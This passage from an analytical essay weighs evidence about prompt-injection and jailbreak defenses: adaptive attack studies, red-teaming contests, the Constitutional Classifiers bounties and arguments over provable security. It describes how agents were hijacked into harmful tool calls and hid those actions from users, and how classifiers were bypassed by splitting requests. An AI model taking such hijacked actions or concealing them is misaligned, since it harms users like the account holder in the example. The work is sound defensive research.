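PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded against SecPO's Qwen model only 1.8% of the time. This is one of SecPO's lowest figures, but it may reflect a weakness in the attack more than the strength of the defense. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defense, also tried PISmith. In most configurations the attacker never earned any reward, so it had no partial success to learn from and couldn't improve. The paper does not report this as a sign of security, because "a failed optimization run is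 not evidence of adaptive robustness". SecPO did train PISmith successfully against Meta SecAlign, where it reached 94.0%, so the attack worked in general. It may still have found too little to learn from against the stronger Qwen model, which makes the 13.3% from the search a safer guide.

### How much depends on the attacker

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured the effect of improving the attacker while keeping the defense the same. They used four Gemini models to attack a range of targets in 100 simulated scenarios. They switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models, so the results describe the models alone. For two of the targets, the table gives the share of scenarios broken within 150 attempts.

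| Attacking model | ASR against Gemini 3.8 Flash | ASR against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66% | 13% |

The three Flash models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon. Zero successes in 100 independent scenarios gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the success rate, but that bound applies only to those weaker attackers. The stronger attacker reached 13% with the same number of attempts. With its full budget of 320 attempts, it reached 34% against Gemini 4 Argon and 90% against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

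These rates do not directly measure how often an attacker could steal data. Kurakin and colleagues made each attacker's goal a random, harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. They wanted to test whether a model follows outside instructions at all, separately from whether it recognizes danger. A model that logs a false health reading on an attacker's orders might still refuse to send out a password. The researchers reply that an attacker could sometimes combine harmless steps to cause harm.

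Their findings also qualify the SecPO result. SecPO used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker in its AgentDojo test, to match the original study. That model dates from 2025, and a current one might do better. SecPO suggests that developers could keep an advantage if leading models refused to help write attacks. It found that several recent models do refuse, but others, including some with open weights, do not.

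### Why the output filter held

In the April 2026 study *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the attacker had ten attempts per round to make a chatbot reveal three secret strings in its system prompt. The attacker never broke the output filter described earlier.

Short tests poorly predicted how long the other defenses would last. In the first 25 rounds, the attacker did not extract all the secrets from any of them. In longer tests, rules against revealing credentials failed in round 49, and marking the user's text failed in round 84. A ranking of instructions, written into the prompt, lasted until round 247, and security rules repeated at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277. The defenses usually failed suddenly, after a long period in which the attacker had obtained almost nothing.

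The filter only had to block any response containing part of the system prompt, which the developer had already supplied. The attacker could persuade the model to say anything, but could not change how the filter's code checked the response.

The way the experiment counted leaks also favored the filter. Like the filter, the scoring program searched for exact matches, in its case of the secrets, the chatbot's name, or seven consecutive words from the system prompt. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it in a simple code, the response could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The authors acknowledge this limitation. Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks shows that the filter reliably removed exact copies, but not that the secrets were safe.

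Another result complicates the claim that only the filter worked. When the researchers combined all the other defenses without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak. The worst response scored 0.10 on their scale, and each secret would have added 0.30, so no response contained an exact copy of a secret. If the harm that matters is losing a secret, the combination also worked, though in a smaller test. The lead author's company, Swept AI, sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

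A similar filter for an agent like Alice's assistant could search outgoing messages for her account number. It could not detect a payment to the wrong person or a misleading summary, because nobody can list those in advance.

### Objections to the retests

Defenders can object that the attackers had unrealistic access. Someone who emails Alice can't watch her assistant's tool calls or read a detector's confidence score, and won't get 800 attempts before she or her provider notices. The attackers in the twelve-defense study also knew the user's exact request, which a stranger would usually have to guess. These advantages probably raised the measured attack success rates.

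They do not explain away the failures, however. An attacker can often practice on a personal account with the same product, or on a private copy of a public detector, and send Alice only the version that worked. Many attacks also needed far fewer than 800 attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, half of the successful searches found a working injection within 14 attempts. MELON failed in most cases even when the attacker knew nothing about it. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's outside safeguards switched on, and broke six of 80 cases within 25 attempts. The rate is low, but it shows that an attacker can get through a deployed set of defenses in relatively few attempts.

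Another complaint is that the researchers chose an attack to suit each defense, so every defense faced the attack most likely to beat it. This is the right test for a claim that no attacker can succeed, since a real attacker will also choose an attack to suit the defense. It is less fair to a defense whose creators made a narrower claim. RAISED's creators claim robustness only to attacks written without reference to the defended model. An adaptive attack can't refute that claim, but it can show that the claim covers few of the attackers a user should worry about. The attacks were also less tailored than the complaint suggests, because Nasr and colleagues used the same general search against eight of the twelve defenses and did not tune its settings.

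The most persuasive objection is that the results are not comparable. The twelve-defense study used four benchmarks and several models, and its criteria for a successful attack ranged from making the model output a chosen word to triggering an unauthorized tool call. StruQ failed in every case and MELON in 95%, but given these differences, that does not show that StruQ is weaker. The AgentDojo results allow fairer comparisons because those defenses faced the same search on the same 80 cases, although differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

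Comparing studies is harder still. Kurakin and colleagues note that most research teams keep their attack programs private for fear of misuse, so others cannot rerun them on new models. The only openly available adaptive attack they could reproduce succeeded in two of 80 cases, while their own succeeded in six. The SecPO team has since released its version of the search that Nasr and colleagues used, after one of the search's creators confirmed that the version was faithful. They put the cost of testing a defense on all 80 cases at under $200 when cheaper models do the attacking and scoring.

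## Human red-teaming and what it leaves unseen

An automated search is easy to repeat, but it explores only the ideas that its attacking model generates, and people bring others. Nasr and colleagues note that in most of computer security, skilled people find the best attacks and use programs mainly to help them. Image classifiers were an exception, because a simple algorithm could find adversarial images far better than any person. Language models have been more like the rest of security. In 2025, automated attacks on them were slow and needed a lot of tuning, and experts routinely did better by trial and error.

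### Designing the exercise

Suppose the maker of Alice's email assistant pays people to attack it. The maker has to decide what the attackers know about the assistant, what they see after each attempt, how long they have, what counts as a success, and what earns a prize. These decisions can change the result as much as the assistant's security does.

Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition, in late 2025 with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Each participant controlled part of one email, file or web page, could read the conversation leading up to it, and knew exactly which action to trigger (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). A stranger who emails an agent's user knows much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the participants' success rates as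 an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn. The bound is not strict, since a more skilled attacker with the same access might do better.

Participants saw the agent's response to every attempt and chose which attempts to submit for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final response hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the response. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. But the model grader judged that Opus hid only 24% of its harmful actions, compared with 53% for Gemini. Attackers therefore got Opus to take the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and Gemini in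 about 16%. An action that sends Alice's account number to a stranger harms her even if the assistant tells her afterward.

Prizes influence what people look for. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, whoever had the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, and anyone could take the prize by finding a shorter one. This kept people working after their first success, but it also rewarded them for shortening a working attack instead of looking for a different weakness.

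Red-teaming can also miss attacks that its judges have trouble grading. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* reports that the organizers began requiring entries in English on the second day because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. A model could do well under that rule and still be easy to attack in Japanese.

### The human arm of the twelve-defense study

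More than 500 people took part in the competition by Nasr and colleagues. Each challenge combined a user task from AgentDojo with an attacker's goal, and participants wrote the injected text. The organizers gave the ten models false names and did not tell participants that some models had defenses. They ran the same challenge with and without each of the five defenses.

Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) and 69 against MELON. They produced another 123 against detectors in the strictest setting. People could evidently defeat a defense without knowing it was there. But the counts can't be used to rank the defenses, because participants attacked each defense on a different task and could each submit many versions of the same attack.

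The share of submissions that succeeded is also hard to interpret, as some of the results show:

| Defense | Model | ASR without defense | ASR with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Protect AI | GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |

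PromptGuard only screens text, so it is unlikely to have made Gemini 2.5 Flash easier to attack. More likely, the two versions of the challenge drew different people, or participants found an attack on one version and then submitted it repeatedly on the other. A controlled experiment would have given both versions the same attackers and the same number of attempts.

### A crowd's success rate and one attacker's

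Nasr and colleagues compared people with their automated search on the 29 scenarios both attempted. Each scenario combined a task, a model and a defense. At least one person succeeded in every scenario. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 attempts on each.

The 100% is the combined result of a crowd, and small chances of success add up across many people just as they do across one attacker's repeated attempts. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will. A crowd can therefore break nearly every scenario even if almost all its members fail at each one.

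Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke about 22 (roughly 75%), slightly more than the 20 broken by the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison was also uneven, because people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, while the search ran only once on each and might have done much better if restarted several times.

The crowd's success rate still matters to a company with millions of users, because many people will attack its product and the first to succeed can share the method. An individual's success rate is more relevant to someone worried about one particular criminal.

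Nasr and colleagues also report three combinations of model and defense with a human success rate of 0.0%, which seems inconsistent with success in every scenario. The competition's judges required the agent to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's, while the automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal. The 0.0% figures may reflect the judges' stricter rule, or those combinations may not have been among the 29.

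Automated attackers have improved since that comparison. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. That model outperformed an ordinary GPT-5.5 on hard injection tasks and did about as well on easy ones. The 69% comes from one 2025 search, so it is a poor guide to what automated attackers can do now.

### Public competitions

Before the Arena, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a larger contest. Gray Swan (2025) published the main figures, and Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* puts the number of participants at nearly 2,000.

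| | Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | March 8 to April 6, 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Targets | 44 harmful behaviors | 41 scenarios |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The similar success rates do not mean that agents were equally secure in both contests, which tested different models. The earlier contest also included direct attacks, while the Arena allowed only indirect ones and usually required them to stay hidden.

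A model can have a low attack success rate per attempt and still fail in many scenarios. The few successful attacks on Opus 4.5 covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the Arena's main rounds. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37.

The Arena also showed that an attack's success against one model depends on which model it was collected from. Dziemian and colleagues collected successful attacks on each model and tried them on the others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A strong model tested only with attacks written for weak ones will look safer than it is. CAISI, the US government center that helped analyze the data, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that competitions are particularly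 useful for models that already resist known attacks.

Gray Swan held further rounds of the series in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. In October it opened its largest contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week through November 2. The contest targets production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in a real product. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the public platform offers only models with their guardrails in place, so the results should be closer to what users experience than results from tests of a bare model.

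Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. In the company's first contest, in 2024, participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill. If successes become rarer in later contests, the cause may be better models, fewer capable attackers, or both.

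### When many successes are one attack

Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each text. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so this method catches only exact copies. When they later grouped successful attacks by similarity, they found 63 nearly identical ones, all written by one participant. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

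This makes it hard to say why successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. Many weaknesses may have remained to be found, or people may have kept reusing attacks that had worked. Dziemian and colleagues link some of the sharper rises to reuse.

Repetition matters even more when developers train a model on the attacks that a red team finds. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., November 2026) tested this by running two automated red-teaming tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither copy had seen in training. They repeated the experiment with a Llama model and with a second training method.

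They also built PIPETTE-Red, a tool that rewards the attacker for finding new kinds of attack. The table gives each trained model's highest attack success rate (ASR) among the three unseen methods.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
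| Qwen3-4B, imitation of safe behavior | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, imitation of safe behavior | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four rows, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. But each rate comes from only 40 cases. The first row compares 19 hijacked cases with 11, and the other rows differ by only one or two. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these cases because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen model, so the rates describe known weak spots.

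He and colleagues suspected that both tools had mostly found the same few tricks in different words. To check, they needed a way to recognize a trick regardless of its wording:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, x, and learns a small set of basic strategies, D. It chooses D so that x ≈ Dγ, where most entries of γ are zero. In words, a few basic strategies combine to give each description.
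3. For a new attack, another language model grades how fully the known strategies explain it, on a scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1.

A score near 1 means the attack rewords a known trick, and one near 0 means it is new. The researchers then used the strategies in each tool's growing collection to explain a separate set of attacks. If the tool kept finding new tricks, the score should have kept rising. With Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60.

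This supports, but does not prove, the researchers' explanation that a model trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick and little else. The collections also differed in size and in how the researchers sampled from them, and language models judged similarity. A large collection was not harmful in itself, since PIPETTE-Red gathered the most attacks, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, and produced the most robust models. *AutoPI* (2026), from the same month, presents another red-teaming method that looks for substantially different attacks.

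The same problem affects reports of failed attacks. Ten thousand failed attempts against a company's agent are much weaker evidence of security if they were all variations on a dozen ideas.

### Two exercises on Constitutional Classifiers

Two long red-teaming exercises on a jailbreak defense from Anthropic support different conclusions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trains classifiers to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the model's answer as the model writes it.

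Anthropic's researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, 183 people actively participated over two months. The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, and nobody succeeded.

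One entry seemed to succeed, but the participant benefited from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer. The researchers did not count it, since the classifier had worked. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about the classifier, but an attacker could have exploited the same error in a real product.

Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, because a strategy that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this rule because they were concerned about people without scientific training, who would need reliable help with most of the steps in making a weapon. The rule would make little sense for prompt injection, where a thief who wants Alice's account number needs to succeed only once.

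From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack an updated version of the system with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

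The private exercise suggested that a universal jailbreak might be out of reach, but participants in the public one found a universal jailbreak with somewhat less effort. This may be partly because the systems differed. The prototype in the private exercise refused far more harmless requests, which made it safer but less useful. Participants in the public exercise could also use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the attacks.

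Chance may also have played a part. Suppose both systems were equally hard to break, and participants found a universal jailbreak once in every 3,700 hours on average. The probability of finding none in 4,720 hours would be

e^(−4720/3700) ≈ 0.28.

The private exercise could therefore have missed a weakness of this kind more than a quarter of the time, even with attackers as good as those in the public one.

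Anthropic has since replaced the design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the old system by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model disguise its answer. The new system classifies each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A probe of the model's internal activity that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

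### What a failed exercise shows

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the new system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and only one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that worked on more than five of the eight target questions. This is good evidence that similar red-teamers would need a lot of time to break the system.

When red-teamers fail to break a defense, the result shows what they could do with the methods they tried, but it is weaker evidence about what other people could do. Cunningham and colleagues ran a red-teaming exercise on an intermediate version of their defense, and participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside this paid program did find some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

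Small counts also make it hard to tell whether a defense has improved. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the intermediate version, compared with one in 198,000 attempts on the new system. That is a higher rate for the intermediate version, but if the new system were no better, red-teamers would still find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time.

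Attackers' failure to break a defense is more informative when the same attackers can break the model without it. People succeeded in 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking when it had no defense, and in 0.4% when MELON defended it. This suggests that MELON made their task harder, even if differences in who took part explain some of the gap. In the challenge with the Protect AI detector, nobody recorded a success against GPT-5 even without the detector, so we can't tell from the failures against the defended version whether the detector added any protection.

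Even a well-designed exercise can miss a weakness that someone could find with moderate effort. If participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,736 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one every 580 hours. At that rate, one person working full time would take about fifteen weeks on average to find one.

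## How to weigh proofs, scores and failed attacks

Observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Herley, the Microsoft researcher who stated this principle, points out that it also makes claims of insecurity impossible to refute, because a system that has survived so far may still be broken later.

### Claims that no observation can refute

This asymmetry has a less obvious consequence for security advice. Let Y be the set of secure email assistants and X the set of assistants with an injection detector. A vendor might make either of these claims:

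- A detector is sufficient for security (X ⊂ Y).
- A detector is necessary for security (Y ⊂ X).

One assistant that has a detector and still leaks Alice's account number refutes the claim that a detector is sufficient for security. Refuting the claim that a detector is necessary would require finding a secure assistant without one. Nobody can observe that an assistant is secure, so the vendor can keep calling the detector necessary whatever happens.

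Herley argues that safeguards pile up for this reason. A new attack can justify adding one, but no observation justifies removing one. For example, someone who followed password advice and gave each of 100 accounts its own random 40-bit password would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorizing 1,362 digits of π.

The milder claim that a safeguard "improves security" is also hard to refute. If people who use it suffer as many thefts as people who don't, its maker can reply that it is a backup that matters only when other defenses fail, as a lifeboat matters only when a ship sinks. Herley proposes stating in advance when the safeguard should make a visible difference. The twelve-defense study allows such a test because its researchers attacked the same models with and without each defense. Their search broke GPT-5 Mini equally often with and without PromptGuard, which counts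 against the claim that PromptGuard protects that model from that attacker.

### Whether a proof escapes the asymmetry

Herley does not object to proofs that a method is sufficient, but notes that they all rest on assumptions about attackers. A successful attack will expose a wrong assumption that attackers cannot do something, but nothing will expose a wrong assumption that they can.

Dongol's fence theorem makes one assumption that could weaken security by underestimating attackers and another that could reduce utility by overestimating them. It assumes that the attacker cannot see refused requests, and one visible error message would show that this is false for a particular product. It also allows for a model that obeys any injected instruction. If that is too pessimistic, no test will prove it, and Alice will keep losing replies that the fence didn't need to block.

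The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk argued that only a formal model can show attacks to be infeasible, since no measurement can. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot agree about measurement but reply that formal reasoning can't show this either, because a proof gives guarantees "only about a mathematical system, not a real-world one". Whether the installed software matches the mathematics has to be checked by observation, which can reveal a mismatch but can't rule one out.

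The proof still makes the question easier to answer, because an engineer can check whether Alice's email program loads remote images, whereas nobody can check every email that might extract her account number.

### The cryptographers' dispute

Cryptographers have argued for twenty years about what such proofs are worth. A typical cryptographic proof shows that anyone who broke a system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, objected that this style of reasoning was often of limited relevance and led to misleading papers. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, replied to an earlier online version and called its claims "utterly wrong". Goldreich acknowledged that he had written dozens of the kind of articles they criticized.

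*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes in detail one of the critics' best cases, which concerns Bluetooth. Two devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, and their owner checks that both display the same six-digit number. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this method was secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. In his proof, Lindell had treated each point as a single object and assumed that the displayed number depended on the whole point. In the real protocol, the number depended on only one of the point's two coordinates. An attacker between the devices could change the other coordinate without changing the display, and in a quarter of attempts both devices ended up with a key the attacker knew.

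Other proofs omitted a channel through which information could leak. Herley and van Oorschot describe an attack on a variant of SSH (a protocol for logging in to remote computers) that researchers had already proved secure. The proof's model left out differences in how real programs report errors, which an attacker could use to recover small amounts of the encrypted text at a time. The CaMeL paper describes a similar error channel in its own system.

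A theorem can also be true but guarantee too little. The designers of MQDSS, a digital signature scheme, proved a general security result and then chose parameters meant to make a forgery take about 2¹²⁸ operations. In 2019 other researchers found an attack that needed 2⁹⁵, more than eight billion times fewer. The attack did not contradict the theorem, which gave no figure for any particular parameters.

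Goldreich blames such failures on bad definitions. Suppose someone defines an encryption scheme as secure if attackers cannot recover its key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted meets that definition, and a proof of this would be correct. In *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), a theoretical computer scientist recalls an operating system designer whose formula was supposed to mean that the system had no leaks, but every mathematical function satisfied it. A useful check on any security definition is therefore to find a system that fails it, as Dongol did with the leaky summarizer.

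Both sides trace the failures to definitions and assumptions, but they disagree about the response. Goldreich wants clearer definitions and more careful proofs, because an adversary will look for the situations that the designer's intuition missed. Goldreich adds that schemes resting on intuition have failed much more often than rigorously analyzed ones, but gives no count. Koblitz and Menezes would replace the phrase "proof of security" with "argument", because people outside a specialty tend to accept a proof without reading it and are more likely to question an argument. They also grant that a proof rules out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others and on the assumptions. It is sound to use the proofs about LLM agents in the same way.

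Goldreich's demand for clear definitions is harder to meet for language models. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer or a natural limit on what an attacker may type, and they see little hope of building defenses on principled foundations. Their pessimism is more justified for jailbreaks than for protecting Alice's account number, because a developer can define exactly what it means for a web request to depend on that number, even though nobody can define a misleading summary as precisely.

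### A calculation with illustrative numbers

Surviving attacks can make it more probable that a defense is robust, but cannot confirm it. How much more probable depends on how often a weak defense would also have survived. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose that 20% of new defenses are robust, meaning that attackers within the threat model almost never succeed. A robust defense passes any test 99% of the time, with the other 1% left for errors such as a grader's false alarm. If a weak defense passes with probability s, Bayes' rule gives

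P(robust | pass) = (0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × s).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 defenses, 200 are robust and 800 are weak. Robust defenses pass a static test 99% of the time and weak ones 90% of the time, so 198 robust and 720 weak defenses pass. A defense that passes has about a 22% chance of being robust, only slightly more than the 20% before the test. If robust defenses survive a strong adaptive test at the same 99% rate but weak ones survive only 10% of the time, 198 robust and 80 weak defenses survive, and the chance rises to about 71%.

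Failure is informative even when the test is easy. Two robust and 80 weak defenses fail the static test, so a defense that fails has only about a 2% chance of being robust. This is a milder form of Herley's asymmetry, with probabilities in place of proof and refutation.

The answer also depends on the starting estimate:

| Chance that a weak defense passes | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
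|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 22% | 52% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 66% |
| 10% | 34% | 71% | 91% |
| 2% | 72% | 93% | 98% |

A good argument for a design can justify a higher starting estimate of its security, and a history of similar designs failing can justify a lower one. Passing an easy test barely changes that estimate.

In practice nobody knows s. Suppose a tester thinks an adaptive attack is equally likely to have been strong (s = 10%) or no better than a static one (s = 90%). If the defense survives, the chance that it is robust rises to 33%, well below 46%, the midpoint of the two earlier answers. The figure is lower because survival also raises the chance that the attack was weak, from 50% to 77%.

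Testers can estimate s by running the same attack on defenses they already know to be weak, as the SecPO team did when it ran PISmith against Meta SecAlign.

Repeating a test helps much only if the new attackers try something different. If a defense starts with a 20% chance of being secure, and a test lets 10% of weak defenses through, passing that test raises the estimate to 71%. Passing a second, independent test with the same error rate raises it to 96%. But if the second attack resembles the first, and 90% of the weak defenses that survived the first also survive the second, the estimate rises only from 71% to 74%.

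Some faults in a test are unrelated to the attacker's strength. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that a guardrail's measured benefit was statistically significant in either three of four comparisons or none, depending only on which text filled a slot inside the defense during scoring. The attack, prompts and judge were the same throughout, so a stronger attack would not have revealed the problem. Rando and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a defense blocks whatever a model judges unsafe and the testers use the same model as their judge. The defense gets a perfect score even if the model judges safety badly.

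### What different people would accept

Some researchers rely mainly on guarantees enforced by software around the model. This is reasonable for harms that a policy can describe, because the guarantee does not depend on guessing the next attack. But it is too strict as a general rule, because no such guarantee covers a misleading summary, and many useful tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present their design patterns as a trade-off between utility and security. These systems have also had few adaptive tests. Narisetty and colleagues left testing CaMeL for future work, and Ma and colleagues later tested it with an attacker that had no information about which defense it faced. Commercial interests are also involved. Narisetty and colleagues' company builds security tools of this kind, and Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, now lists an affiliation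 with AI Sequrity Company.

Other people argue that several imperfect layers can reduce harm enough. *AutoPI* describes a growing view that developers can contain prompt injection but will probably never eliminate it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from studies of model-level defenses that these defenses only partially reduce risk. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried but still call them a "useful—but limited" component, because detectors stop some unsophisticated attackers.

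How much that is worth depends on which attackers do the damage. Suppose a company faces 1,000 crude attacks with a 10% success rate and ten skilled ones with a 50% success rate. A detector that stops 90% of the successful crude attacks and none of the skilled ones cuts the number of successful attacks from 105 to 15. But if each skilled success does 100 times as much damage as a crude one, the same detector cuts total damage by only 15%. Direct evidence from users would be better than such guesses, but it is hard to collect. Herley estimates that if an attack harms one user in a million each year, measuring the effect of a safeguard would take several years and millions of users.

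Many of Nasr's coauthors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and companies that sell agents benefit when customers accept the remaining risk. That commercial interest hardly explains the paper's results, which include the failure of a Google product.

One of those coauthors, Schulhoff, is much harsher about detectors. Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* argues that automated red-teaming products and guardrails add little. Every current model has weaknesses, so an automated attacker will always find some, and the vendor can then sell a guardrail to fix them. A test that every system fails cannot distinguish a good system from a bad one unless the vendor also reports how much effort each break took.

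Schulhoff's arguments against guardrails vary more in strength. The claim that vendors test them on old attacks is consistent with the retests. The argument that a guardrail with a 99% catch rate still misses an astronomical number of possible prompts proves little, because security depends on how hard it is to find the missed prompts that are useful to an attacker. Schulhoff also reports that guardrails did not discourage people in red-teaming competitions, but those people were there to break the defenses, and an attacker with easier targets might give up sooner.

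The practical advice is better founded. Schulhoff tells companies to hire someone who understands the subject, restrict permissions, run untrusted code in a sandbox, and aim red-teaming at the connections between a model and other software. Schulhoff sells courses, certification and red-teaming engagements, and so gains if companies spend on expertise instead of guardrails. The post also misdescribes CaMeL, according to its own correction dated February 10, 2026.

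Many researchers also want adaptive testing to be a condition of publishing a defense. Nasr and colleagues come close to demanding this. They want designers to attack their own defenses by hand and to release code that others can easily attack. They also warn against treating their automated attacks as a target, since a defense could end up stopping only those attacks. Two members of the group, Schulhoff and Michael Ilie, are affiliated with HackAPrompt, a red-teaming business that might gain customers from such a rule.

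One reason for caution, given in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026), is that an attack paper needs to break only one system under favorable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defense to withstand many attacks on many models without losing utility. Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. At security conferences and journals, the counts were 189 and 90. These counts don't show what causes the imbalance, and Zhang acknowledges that companies keep many of their defenses private.

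The difference in standards mostly follows from Herley's asymmetry, so a fair rule would match the test to the claim. A paper that claims security against informed attackers should include adaptive attacks, while one that claims only to block known attacks with little overhead could publish a static score and state in its abstract that the claim covers only known attacks. Expense is no longer much of an excuse for omitting adaptive attacks when a defense runs on AgentDojo, because the SecPO team has released an inexpensive adaptive test.

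### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Goldreich's requirements for practical cryptography can serve as its outline: a clear goal, clear assumptions, and a rigorous demonstration that the system meets the goal if the assumptions hold. The developer then adds tests of the assumptions.

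For Alice's assistant, the goal might be that nobody who can only send her email can learn her account number through the assistant's tool calls. The demonstration would be the fence theorem, applied to an agent with a fixed plan. Part of the case might look like this:

| Assumption | How to test it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can reach tools only through the monitor | Review the code and compare the tools' own logs with the monitor's | A tool call that the monitor did not record |
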